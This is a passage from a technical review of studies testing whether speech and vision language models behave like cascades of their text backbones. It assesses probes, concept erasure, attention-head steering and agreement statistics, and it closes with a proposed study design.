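However, the character probe recovers only 26% of the characters even from the last layer of Whisper, so a low score does not show that the text is absent. The probe can also output at most one character per vector, and Ultravox's connector merges neighbouring encoder frames, which may leave fewer vectors than characters. This limit could partly explain the 0.03 at Ultravox's first layer.

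### The logit lens and the decoded text

Before layer 16 in Ultravox, almost none of the tokens from the logit lens match the transcript. The share that matches reaches 15% at layer 24, 17% at layer 28 and 34% at layer 31, the last layer. For a sentence that mentions the House of Commons on 27 April 1992, the lens produced "the House of Commons in July".

The 34% is a loose measure. A token counts as a match if it appears anywhere in the transcript, so common words such as "the" can match by chance. Comparing the decoded tokens with transcripts of other sentences would show how often this happens. The figures for the two models aren't directly comparable, since Billa decoded only the audio positions in Ultravox but all positions in Qwen2-Audio.

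Timing is a more serious problem. Later positions get information about the audio through attention, which uses each layer's input, not its output. If the 34% describes the last layer's output at the audio positions, no later layer can use that text, so it can't affect the answer. The text may be a by-product of earlier processing that does affect the answer, but then the 15% to 17% a few layers earlier is the better estimate of how much readable text the model could have used.

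Billa next tested whether the decoded text is enough to reproduce Ultravox's answers. He gave the tokens decoded from layer 31 to a second copy of Ultravox's backbone, along with the same question. This is in effect a matched cascade whose transcript is decoded from Ultravox's own hidden states.

| Task | Options | Kappa with Ultravox, decoded text | Kappa with Ultravox, Whisper transcript | Accuracy from decoded text | Ultravox's accuracy |
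|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 4 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 2 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense | 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion | 7 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

On the news-topic task, the decoded text works as well as a proper transcript, even though at most about a third of its tokens are correct. A few keywords are enough to identify the topic, so even a kappa of 0.93 doesn't prove that Ultravox has recovered the sentence.

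On sentiment, the second copy of the backbone scores close to chance when given the decoded text, while Ultravox gets 84% right. Ultravox must be using information about the recording that the lens doesn't decode into readable words. That information could still be about the words, since losing a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a film review, and the backbone does much better with a real transcript. So the result doesn't refute the cascade equivalence hypothesis, but three of the four tasks now lack evidence that readable text inside the model drives the answer.

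### Erasing text from the hidden states

Finding text in the hidden states doesn't show that the model depends on it, so Billa tested this with LEACE, a concept erasure method. Given hidden states and labels, LEACE removes the directions a linear probe could use to predict the labels, while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Billa applied it at all nine probed layers on every step, including while the model generated its answer.

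He removed several kinds of information. One eraser targeted the identity of the first word in the sentence, which he used as a stand-in for text in general. Others targeted the sequence of characters, the number of times each character occurs, and pitch with loudness. As a control, he removed random directions, the same number as for the first word. These are Ultravox's accuracies:

| Information removed | Dimensions | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion |
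|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% |
| First word | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Character sequence | 49 | 9.0% | 63.8% | 44.9% | 3.1% |
| Character counts | 48 | 5.9% | 19.4% | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
| Uniform guessing | | 25% | 50% | 20% | 14% |

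Billa concludes that text representations are causally necessary, because removing them destroys performance and removing random directions does not. Qwen2-Audio also scores 0.0% on every task when he removes the first-word directions.

The zeros are too low to support that conclusion. A model that had lost all information about a film review but still answered "positive" or "negative" would be right about half the time. To score 0% with those two answers, it would have to pick the wrong one every time, which requires information about the right one. Much more likely, the model stopped producing usable answers. The first word of a news story also rarely determines its topic, so the erasure must have removed far more than its label suggests.

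Such a breakdown is plausible because Billa fitted the erasers on the hidden states of audio, but they also acted on the words the model was writing. He notes that the usual version of LEACE, which also uses the average hidden state, made the models collapse during generation, so he switched that part off. The remaining erasure could still remove directions that a language model needs to produce any word.

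The random control rules out the explanation that removing any 159 directions would have the same effect. With random directions removed, Ultravox loses only 4.0 points on news and 1.5 on sentiment, though it loses 11.8 on commonsense questions and 21.9 on emotion. The control matches the number of directions removed but does not control for the amount of disruption. On average, 159 random directions out of 4,096 contain about 4% of a hidden state's squared length, and the first-word directions may contain much more.

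So the erasure shows that these directions matter to the language model, but not that Ultravox uses an internal transcript to answer. The test would be more informative if the tester compared only the probabilities of the answer options, so that a model without the relevant information would score near chance instead of zero. The tester could also apply the same erasure while the model reads the typed sentence. If the model failed there too, the erasure would have damaged its general ability to answer.

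Erasing pitch and loudness gives results that are easier to interpret for Ultravox. It lowers accuracy by 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm, which fits the VoxParity result that Ultravox gains nothing detectable from sound. But the same two-dimensional erasure lowers accuracy by 19.6 points on commonsense questions, where tone is irrelevant. Billa suggests the probe may have captured peculiarities of the synthetic voices used for those questions.

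Removing pitch and loudness from Qwen2-Audio's hidden states lowers its accuracy on emotion by 18.0 points, but removing random directions lowers it by 24.4 points. Removing pitch and loudness also makes the text in the hidden states harder to recover. Billa takes the 18.0-point drop as a sign that the model makes some use of tone, but he advises caution about the emotion results because any disturbance seems to affect them.

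### Attention heads chosen on text

Das tests inheritance more directly by selecting components in a text model and using them to control an audio model. In each recording, six people read aloud in turn for five seconds each, and the audio model has to describe what one of them talks about. Without this control, Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and SALMONN describe the right speaker on 6% to 16% of trials, while guessing would give 16.7%.

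To find heads that follow the speaker in question, Das gives the text model six written passages labelled Segment 1 to Segment 6 and asks about each in turn. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of a head's attention that goes to segment $j$ when the question is about segment $i$. The head's score is

$$s = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{A_{ii}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}A_{ij}}$$

A head scores 1/6 if it always divides its attention equally among the segments, and 1 if it attends only to the segment the question is about. Das records the layer and head number of the hundred highest-scoring heads. He then intervenes on the heads with the same layer and number in the audio model, making them attend more to one chosen speaker and less to the other five.

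A program compares the resulting description with the six transcripts. If it can't match the description to any speaker, the trial counts as a failure.

| Audio model | Text model | Right speaker, heads chosen on text | Right speaker, random heads | Shared heads out of 100 | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 95.0% | 12.5% | 66 | 24.5 |
| Ultravox | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0% | 45.0% | 71 | 19.9 |
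| SALMONN | Vicuna-13B | 80.8% | 15.0% | 74 | 19.5 |

Heads selected without any audio can therefore direct an audio model to a chosen speaker. They do nearly as well as the heads Das selected using recordings, which succeed on 90.7% to 99.0% of trials. As the last two columns show, between 66 and 74 of the hundred heads appear in both selections, when about 20 would be expected if one set were drawn at random from the same layers.

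The result for Qwen2-Audio is the most surprising, because the heads are in the same locations as in the text model even though the weights differ. Ultravox has a frozen backbone, so its heads are identical to the text model's. Audio in Ultravox could still have relied on different heads from the written passages, but it mostly relied on the same ones.

The table reports only one random draw of heads per model. For Ultravox, Das drew ten more random sets, matched layer by layer to the heads he had found with audio, and tested them on other recordings. Their success rates ranged from 0.7% to 66.3%. The 85.0% for heads chosen on text is higher than all ten, but the table's 45.0% for random heads could easily have been much higher or lower with a different draw.

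Das tested whether the heads work because the audio model shares them with its text model, but does not claim that this is the reason. From the hundred heads found with audio, he steered with only the shared ones, then with an equal number drawn at random from the same hundred. Steering with the shared heads succeeded on 97.5% of trials in Qwen2-Audio and 95.0% in Ultravox, compared with 93.6% and 91.7% for the random ones. In SALMONN the random heads did better, at 86.4% against 77.5%. Most of the hundred heads are shared, so the random draws were about 70% shared, which makes any effect of sharing hard to detect.

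Steering with the heads that aren't shared gives a wider contrast. In Qwen2-Audio, steering with those 34 heads succeeded on 27.5% of trials, while three random draws of 34 from the hundred heads averaged 64.4%. This gap is weak evidence for sharing, because the three draws ranged from 35.8% to 89.2%, and a fourth random draw would fall below all three a quarter of the time. In SALMONN, steering with the unshared heads worked slightly better than with the random draws. Das concludes that none of the three models' results settles the question.

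The steering also shows what these heads can do under outside control, not how the models normally work, since they fail at the task without it. In Ultravox, at the strength where the steering reaches its full effect, only 17% of the attention that the chosen speaker gains comes from the other speakers. The words of the prompt supply 42%, and the start of the sequence, where language models tend to place surplus attention, supplies 41%. All three models ran with weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have changed the ranking of the heads.

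Still, this is better evidence of inherited mechanisms than the erasure is, because the models kept answering and their answers changed in the direction Das chose.

### Text reasoning after training on images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* that multimodal training changes how the language model handles text itself. If so, inheritance would be a poor description of the backbone's role. They tested ten image models on written tasks with no pictures. Some tasks involve space, such as working out whether a set of directions leads back to the start. Others need only formal rules, such as evaluating a logical expression.

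For most of the models, they averaged the hidden states at text positions and at image positions and took the difference as a direction $v$. For Chameleon-7B they used the embeddings of text and image tokens instead. They then removed some or all of each hidden state's component along that direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h^\top v)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component completely. If the model does not use the direction when it reads text, its answers should stay the same.

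In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy on the directions task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also ran a kind of control that Billa's erasure lacks. They tested 20 random directions, each scaled to remove as much from each hidden state as the real direction did, and none matched its effect.

However, Chameleon-7B is a poor model for this test. The directions task has yes-or-no answers, and the model scores only 42.0% before the intervention and 14.4% after it. As with Billa's zeros, scores that far below 50% suggest that many answers were unusable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for Chameleon's yes-or-no tasks and base their strongest claims on tests where they checked that the model still gave complete answers.

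In the clearest of those tests, Qwen3-VL-8B chooses from four options what someone would see from another viewpoint. Accuracy falls from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easy version and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the hard one, though the model still completes almost all its answers. Chance is 25%, so these scores are consistent with a model that has lost the relevant information but can still choose an option. Intervening on random directions changes the score by at most 4 points.

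Qwen3-VL-8B therefore does use this direction when it reasons about space in text. Whether multimodal training put it there is a separate question. To answer it, Zhang and colleagues applied directions from the multimodal models to related text models. The table shows how many points more accuracy fell on spatial tasks than on control tasks:

| Multimodal model | Effect in that model | Text model | Effect of the same direction there |
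|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 32.0 | LLaMA-7B | Little change on any task |
| BAGEL | 16.8 | Qwen2.5-7B | About 0 |
| Janus-Pro | 8.0 | DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 2.4 to 3.6, within the random range |
| Qwen2.5-VL | | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.0 | Qwen3-8B | About 34 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training introduced the dependence in Chameleon and amplified an existing one in the Qwen models, but comparing Chameleon with LLaMA-7B can't support the first claim. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and images together, so LLaMA-7B is not its backbone, although the two have similar architectures. There is no reason to expect a direction in one model's hidden states to mean anything in a separately trained model.

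BAGEL and Janus-Pro make better test cases because they started from a Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek language model. In both, the direction has a selective effect in the multimodal model and little or none in the text model, which is consistent with a change during training. But extensive training can also rotate a model's internal directions without changing how it reasons. A direction taken from the finished model would then miss the original mechanism. BAGEL's result has a further weakness, because removing the direction at the same strength lowers its school mathematics score by 53.6 points. In one run, the removal also lowered accuracy on the directions task from 58.0% to 3.6%, which again looks like a failure to answer.

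The Qwen results mostly suggest that the mechanism is inherited from the text backbone. Qwen2.5-7B, which its developers document as text-only, already depends on the direction for spatial tasks. In the Qwen3 pair, the effect is no larger in the multimodal model than in its backbone. The main difference is that removing the direction lowers the backbone's scores by about 5 points on every task but does not affect the multimodal model's control tasks. This suggests that training made the mechanism more specialised, but there is little sign that it became stronger.

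"Vision-shaped" may also be too narrow a name for what the direction does. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B keep track of objects' colours through a series of repaintings, a task with no spatial element. Removing the direction lowered its score by 20.7 points after three repaintings and 52.0 after twelve, more than on the viewpoint questions. On the directions task, removing it hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's score. The direction may help the model keep track of several facts at once, which spatial tasks also require.

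Multimodal training can change text behaviour. LLaVA, for example, scored 14 points lower than its backbone on written tests. But finding that a multimodal model uses a visual direction does not by itself show that its text backbone worked differently.

### Where internal and behavioural results agree and clash

Billa points out that Ultravox has more readable text in its last layer than Qwen2-Audio and also agrees more with its cascade. With only two models, the two rankings had a 50% chance of matching by luck. His character probe also gives the opposite ranking, recovering more text from Qwen2-Audio at both the first and the last layer, and his comparison used the wrong backbone for Qwen2-Audio. Internal text therefore does not yet reliably predict behavioural agreement.

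The evidence from attention heads conflicts more clearly with the evidence from behaviour. Heads chosen on a text model control Qwen2-Audio better than Ultravox, although Qwen2-Audio's answers agree less with a text model's answers than Ultravox's do. SALMONN shares the most heads with its backbone, yet it was 27 points less accurate than its matched cascade on Wan and colleagues' questions about long recordings.

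The circuits that Cho and colleagues found may explain how this is possible. Das measured attention from the end of the prompt, which is roughly where speech and text share most of their components. At the positions of the sentence itself, Qwen2-Audio processes the two almost separately. If it recovers the words poorly there, even identical later components will produce different answers. This fits the 15.6 points it loses when the same questions are given as speech instead of text. Shared components and low agreement are therefore compatible, so measuring one does not replace measuring the other.

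Internal evidence also helps explain the conflict tests, in which models often follow a wrong transcript even though they can answer from the recording. Cho and colleagues removed the text circuit at the positions of the written sentence by setting its components to their average values. Averaged over four kinds of conflict, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 39% to 78% in Qwen2-Audio and from 28% to 90% in Ultravox. The information from the recording was evidently still present inside the models when they followed the text.

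Cho and colleagues describe the text circuit as actively suppressing the audio, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because disabling the circuit also removes the influence of the competing sentence. A model that gave text more weight than audio, without suppressing the audio, would behave the same way. Qwen2-Audio's 78% is also close to the 77.9% it scored with only the recording in Billa's conflict study, although the recordings were different.

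Their other intervention leaves the written sentence in place and copies the hidden states of the audio from a late layer into an earlier one, so that the later layers process them again. Across eight languages, the share of answers that followed the audio rose from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox. The gain confirms that the late hidden states hold usable information about the recording, but again it doesn't distinguish suppression from a preference for text.

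Within a single model, too, how much a probe can learn from a direction in the hidden states may not show how much that direction influences the answer. At the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B where removing the visual direction does the most damage, Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish the directions task from the logical expressions task using one direction in the hidden states at a time. Random directions succeeded 82.5% of the time on average, and the direction that matters for spatial reasoning only 54.0%.

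A tester could connect the behavioural and internal evidence by dividing the items according to whether the multimodal model and its backbone gave the same answer, then measuring the overlap between the speech and text circuits in each group. If the overlap were equally high in both groups, the tester could learn little from shared components about which answers a model inherits. Billa, Das, and Cho and colleagues mostly average their internal measurements over many items, which hides any difference between the groups.

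## What high agreement shows and what it does not

If a speech model and its backbone give the same answer almost every time, it is tempting to conclude that the model gains little from hearing the recording. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The multimodal model, given recordings, and its backbone, given transcripts, answer almost every item alike.
2. The multimodal model matches its backbone more often than it matches unrelated language models.
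3. For enough of the items, the right answer depends on something the transcript leaves out.
4. Therefore the audio pathway (the encoder and connector) adds little beyond the words.

The same reasoning applies to pictures and captions. The qualifier "beyond the words" is needed because a speech model can't match a backbone that reads transcripts unless it recovers most of the words from the sound.

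Billa's results for Ultravox never satisfy steps 1 and 3 on the same items. The highest kappas, 0.75 to 0.93, come from tasks he chose because a transcript is enough to solve them. On emotion and sarcasm, where the voice should matter, kappa with the matched cascade is only 0.52 and 0.55. The evidence that Ultravox makes little use of tone is therefore its low accuracy on those two tasks and the erasure experiment. Billa also concludes that speech models are expensive cascades in most deployed uses, which assumes that a transcript is enough for most deployed requests. He didn't test that assumption, because his six benchmarks are not a sample of real requests.

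### Other reasons for matching answers

Two systems can give the same answer because they misrecognise speech in the same way. Ultravox's encoder was initialised from Whisper's, and Billa's cascades use Whisper as their speech recogniser. In one of his examples, "mountie" becomes "Amante", and both systems answer New York City instead of Toronto. The shared error may come from how the systems process audio rather than from the text backbone.

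On the news task, Billa reports that 81% of the shared errors occurred despite a correct transcription, so the language model is the more likely source of those errors. On the film reviews, 66% of the shared errors involve a faulty transcript, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all transcripts were faulty. Giving the backbone the exact text, or a transcript from a recogniser unrelated to Whisper, would show how much of the agreement depends on shared transcription errors.

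The format of the test can also produce matches. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns across 24 models in the questions they get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which followed the letter when Ali rotated the options. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so many comparisons may be unaffected. But a multimodal model could inherit such a preference from its backbone, and the two would then match on questions neither can answer. Rotating the options exposes these matches. Ali also found that using one random seed for every question in a run creates patterns that independent draws don't have, so repeated runs should not share seeds.

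Two systems can also agree because both are right for different reasons. If a cheerful voice reads a cheerful sentence, one system can answer from the voice and the other from the words. Agreement on wrong answers is more informative, because two systems that reason differently are less likely to make the same unusual mistake.

### Errors that unrelated models share

How unusual a shared mistake is depends on how often unrelated models also make it. Billa finds that Ultravox's same-wrong-answer rates are 2.9 to 4.1 times what uniform guessing would produce. The ratio is highest for emotion, although the rate itself is lowest there (0.68), and lowest for news, where the rate is highest (0.96). Emotion has seven options and news has only four, so the ratio mostly reflects the number of options.

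Unrelated language models also agree far more often than uniform guessing would predict. In Kim and colleagues' data, 97.5% of model pairs on one leaderboard and every pair on the other exceed that baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds a similar pattern in forecasts, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation is automatic, because forecasters who all say 50% make identical errors whatever happens.

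The baseline seems to rise as models improve. In February 2025, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the increase. On the leaderboard where the average same-wrong-answer rate is 0.60, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts a rate of about 0.74 for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 0.02.

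This matters for a borderline result such as a rate of 0.85, which is 62% of the way from 0.60 to 1 but only 42% of the way from 0.74 to 1. If the trend has continued since 2025, the gap between a model's backbone and a good unrelated model will be even narrower.

Better baselines are available. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions it got wrong, which preserves its preference for particular letters but ignores how tempting each option is. Tieman and Markou's baseline accounts for that, but their 38 models still share more errors than it predicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averages 0.167 for the pairs of models whose free-text replies have the most similar sequential patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. The baseline appears to assume that each model's errors fall evenly across questions,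 so some of the excess may come from questions that are hard for many models. Still, the difference between the two averages is a reason to choose reference models whose replies differ in these patterns.

Shared errors can still be evidence of a shared backbone, but the comparison has to be with real models. Billa makes this comparison and finds that matched pairs share more errors than mismatched ones, which supports step 2. His kappas are harder to interpret because the mismatched cascade is more accurate than Ultravox on CommonsenseQA (79.3% against 70.5%). With that gap, the two must give different answers to at least 8.8% of the questions, so part of the rise in kappa from 0.65 for the mismatched pair to 0.78 for the matched pair may come from closer accuracy.

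A tester can get stronger evidence by selecting questions on which the backbone repeatedly gives a wrong answer that few other models give. If unrelated models choose that wrong answer 5% of the time and the multimodal model chooses it 60% of the time, common misconceptions are a poor explanation for its agreement with the backbone.

### Whether the items can reveal a difference

Many benchmark items can't show whether a model uses sound. On the three audio benchmarks that Foo and colleagues tested, the models answered only 22% to 30% of items correctly with the audio and incorrectly without it. The share that tests the use of sound is even smaller, because some speech questions could be answered equally well from a transcript.

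VoxParity's calls are better suited to the purpose. Mangla reports that Whisper's transcripts omit 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events, so a language model that reads the transcripts can't respond to most of those cues.

Choosing the items that a model fails without the sound or picture takes less work than building new ones, but the list depends on the model. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) does this for about 263,000 video questions. Without the video, GPT-5-mini fails 69.1% of them and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fails 75.5%. Both models fail 68.7% of the questions that at least one of them fails, which the paper describes as high agreement. But two unrelated lists of those lengths would overlap by 56% on the same measure, and the kappa between the two models' failures is only 0.33. It is safer to build items in which the words stay fixed and the right answer changes with the sound.

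### Rare cases in an average

Even if some items can reveal a difference, an average may hide it. Suppose sound decides the answer on a share $s$ of the items. If the multimodal model matches its backbone at rate $h$ on those items and at rate $g$ on the rest, overall agreement is

$$A = (1-s)\,g + s\,h$$

Suppose 5% of items are decisive ($s$ = 0.05) and two models each match their backbone on 96% of the rest ($g$ = 0.96). The first model never uses sound, so it also matches on 96% of the decisive items, and its overall agreement $A$ is 96%. The second model does use sound and might match on only 10% of the decisive items, because the transcript leads the backbone to the wrong answer. Its overall agreement is still 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.917, or 91.7%.

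The 91.7% agreement rate alone is not enough to identify its cause. A model that ignores tone but mishears slightly more often could also match its backbone on 91.7% of items of every kind. Both models would then have 917 matches on 1,000 items. On the 50 decisive items, however, the model that uses sound has 5 matches and the one that ignores tone has about 46, so those items would be enough to distinguish the two models.

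Something that matters on 5% of requests can fairly be said to add little if the items are a random sample of real use and all mistakes are equally serious. Benchmarks are rarely such a sample, and missing a medical monitor is more serious than misfiling a news story. High agreement does establish an upper limit on how many answers can change. If two systems agree on 96% of the items, replacing one with the other changes at most 4% of the answers to those items, whatever the reason.

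The same dilution can happen within a single long answer. Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Escape the Language Prior*, measure how much the audio changes a model's uncertainty about each token:

$$\Delta h_t = H(p_{\text{text}}) - H(p_{\text{audio}})$$

$H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, computed first without the recording and then with it. Many tokens are ordinary wording that the model can predict from text, while fewer depend on the sound. If a tester averages token agreement over the whole reply, a word that depends on the sound, such as "relieved", counts no more than "the".

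This measure can miss some uses of sound. Both runs include everything the model has written so far, so once it has written that the speaker sounds relieved, later tokens may no longer depend on the recording. If the audio shifts a model's prediction from 90% "disappointed" and 10% "relieved" to the reverse, the entropy doesn't change. Xiao and colleagues also find that attention to the audio falls close to zero late in long reasoning. The model may have stopped using the sound, or it may be working from its own earlier description.

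### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement does not show that a model uses anything in the audio beyond the words. Qwen2-Audio barely beats guessing on sarcasm, and its kappa with its cascade on that task is only 0.05. Phi-4-Multimodal has a kappa of 0.23 on emotion and gets 30.2% right, while a cascade with Qwen2.5-7B gets 51.8% from the transcript. Both models behave differently from a text-only system but do not perform better. Billa draws much the same conclusion.

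Several faults lower agreement even when tone has no effect. Noise or a weak encoder can make a model miss words. Multimodal training can also change the language model. For example, Kim, Choi and colleagues found that LLaVA was much less accurate on plain text than its backbone. A model can also respond differently to the same words depending on their format. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribed pictures of text almost perfectly, with overlap scores of 99.97 and 99.56 out of 100 on two datasets. Yet its tendency to adopt a passage's answer still depended on whether the passage came as text or as a picture.

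Using the wrong backbone in the cascade can lower agreement and make it look as if a model is using the sound of speech. On sarcasm, Ultravox's kappa is 0.25 with a cascade built on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.55 with one built on the correct backbone. Someone who saw only the 0.25 might have concluded that Ultravox hears sarcasm in the speaker's voice. Billa's cascade for Qwen2-Audio also used the wrong backbone, which may have lowered that model's kappas in the same way.

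Disagreement between the multimodal model and its text backbone can be evidence that the multimodal model uses the audio. On items where the sound decides the answer, the multimodal model should be right and the backbone wrong much more often than the reverse.

### Three meanings of "adds little"

"The sound adds little" can mean three different things, which call for different remedies. With the recording of the host and the guest, they look like this:

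| Meaning | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The recording holds no further information about the answer | The question is whether the guest is arriving or leaving | Attentive listeners do no better than careful readers |
| The recording holds more information, but the model does not use it | The relief is audible, and the model still answers "disappointed" | Listeners beat readers, but the model's answers don't follow changes in tone |
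| The model can use it, but these items do not reward it | The model recognises relief, but the test asks only about the guest's movements | The same model does well on questions about tone |

High agreement is consistent with all three cases. Better training would be wasted in the first but could help in the second, and the third needs a different test.

Billa argues for the second case, but the traces of pitch his probes recover are not by themselves information about sarcasm. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) comes closer by probing for speaking style itself. Simple classifiers identify the style from the encoder's output with about 82% to 85% accuracy, while the models' answers reflect it only 19.7% to 53.7% of the time.

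The paper finds different causes in different models. In Qwen2-Audio, the style information reaches the language model, which relies on the meaning of the words instead. In Chroma, the information disappears where the audio part passes its output to the language model. Later layers seem to recover some of it, so either the probe missed it at that point or the model inferred the style from context. In Omni, the third model, the language model uses the sound but describes it in terms that don't match the dataset's labels. The gap therefore overstates how much information goes unused, because a classifier learns the labels from examples, while a model answering a prompt may have to guess them.

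Writing the missing information into the text helps to locate the failure. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests audio models as judges of replies and includes a control in which the judge reads a transcript marked with the true emotions. A model that succeeds with the marked transcript but fails with the recording can use the information when it is written down. If the model fails with both, better audio perception alone won't fix the problem. A direct question about the sound, like the one in VoxParity, then shows whether the model recognised the cue.

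### Models with no backbone to run

Outsiders cannot test whether a closed model's answers come from a particular backbone. High agreement with an open cascade might reflect a common origin, similar training data or good accuracy in both systems. Even near-perfect agreement on errors, like that between the models from Google and Writer, is a reason to ask whether the models are connected, but it does not prove that they are.

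Testing whether sound adds anything is easier, because Mangla's comparison with the text twin doesn't need a backbone. For the five voice systems that don't accept text, he could only compare their accuracy with the cascade's, and none was more accurate. That comparison doesn't separate the use of sound from the quality of the language model, so a system with a weak language model could use the sound well and still be less accurate than the cascade.

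Models trained on several modalities from the start, like those of Wu and colleagues, have no text backbone, so there is no inherited behaviour to measure. A tester can still check whether such a model answers a picture as it would answer a caption. The comparisons between typed and pictured text by van Sprang and colleagues also don't require a backbone.

Apertus 1.5, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, falls in between. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the developers add images and audio to a text model through further pre-training, and that they turn both into discrete tokens instead of using separate encoders. The earlier text model can serve as a reference, but so much further training may have changed how the new model handles text. A tester should compare the two on plain text first, because if they already disagree there, a disagreement on audio is little evidence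 of how the new model handles sound.

### A minimal study

A study that could support or refute the inference needs no new methods, but it does need more reference runs than most published comparisons have. For a speech model, these would be enough:

| Run | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Multimodal model with the recording, twice | The behaviour under test and its ordinary variation |
| Multimodal model with the exact transcript | Separates the effect of sound from the effect of changed weights |
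| Backbone with the exact transcript, twice | The main comparison and its ceiling |
| Backbone with a recogniser's transcript | Shows the effect of lost words |
| At least three unrelated language models with the exact transcript | The lower reference point |
| Multimodal model and backbone with the question only | Finds items that need no recording |
| Backbone with the transcript and a description of the sound | Checks that the backbone could use the cue if it had it |

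The tester should first confirm the backbone's identity from the developers' report and the model's dimensions. If the developers froze the backbone, it should also give the same answers as the text twin under the same settings. The unrelated models should be about as accurate as the backbone, and the recogniser should not share its encoder with the multimodal model.

The test needs about 1,000 text-sufficient questions about natural speech to measure inheritance, and 200 pairs of recordings to measure the use of sound. Both recordings in a pair contain the same words, but the way they are spoken or the background differs, and so does the right answer. Listeners should be able to answer correctly for both recordings, while people who only read the words should be unable to tell them apart. Rotating the answer options throughout the test guards against a model's preference for one letter.

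A system that ignores the sound gives both versions of a pair the same answer, so it can't get both right. But a model's answers might also vary with the sound for no good reason. To allow for this, the tester counts the pairs in which both answers are right, $r$, and the pairs in which the model gives each version the other's answer, $w$. Random variation produces both patterns equally often, so the useful effect of sound is

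$$D = \frac{r - w}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs. If $r$ is 60 and $w$ is 10 out of 200, $D$ is 0.25. If both are 10, $D$ is 0, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. The tester should declare in advance how small an effect counts as "little".

For the text-sufficient questions, raw agreement and CAPA cover all the answers, and the same-wrong-answer rate covers the shared failures. The tester should resample whole questions or pairs when computing intervals, and report the two kinds of item separately. These results would then support different claims:

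| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| On text-sufficient items, the multimodal model matches its backbone about as often as the backbone matches itself | A matched cascade could replace it for requests of this kind |
| It shares the backbone's wrong answers clearly more often than unrelated models do | Some of its behaviour comes from this backbone |
| Its text twin matches the backbone, but the model with the recording does not | The difference arises in processing the audio, not in handling text |
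| $D$ is within the declared margin of zero, and the backbone succeeds with a description | The audio pathway adds little that the model uses, even where sound matters |
| The same, and the model can name the cue when asked | The model recognises the cue but does not act on it |
| $D$ is clearly above zero | The model uses sound, however high its overall agreement |
| Agreement is low and $D$ is near zero | The model differs from its backbone for some reason other than better hearing |

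To find out how much this matters for a particular product, the tester also needs a sample of real requests to estimate how often sound decides the answer. If the model is closed, the tester can't run the backbone separately or make claims about inheritance, but can still measure $D$. For images, the tester should write the captions first and then find pairs of pictures that fit the same caption but call for different answers. A caption written afterwards could give the answer away or be worded to leave it out.
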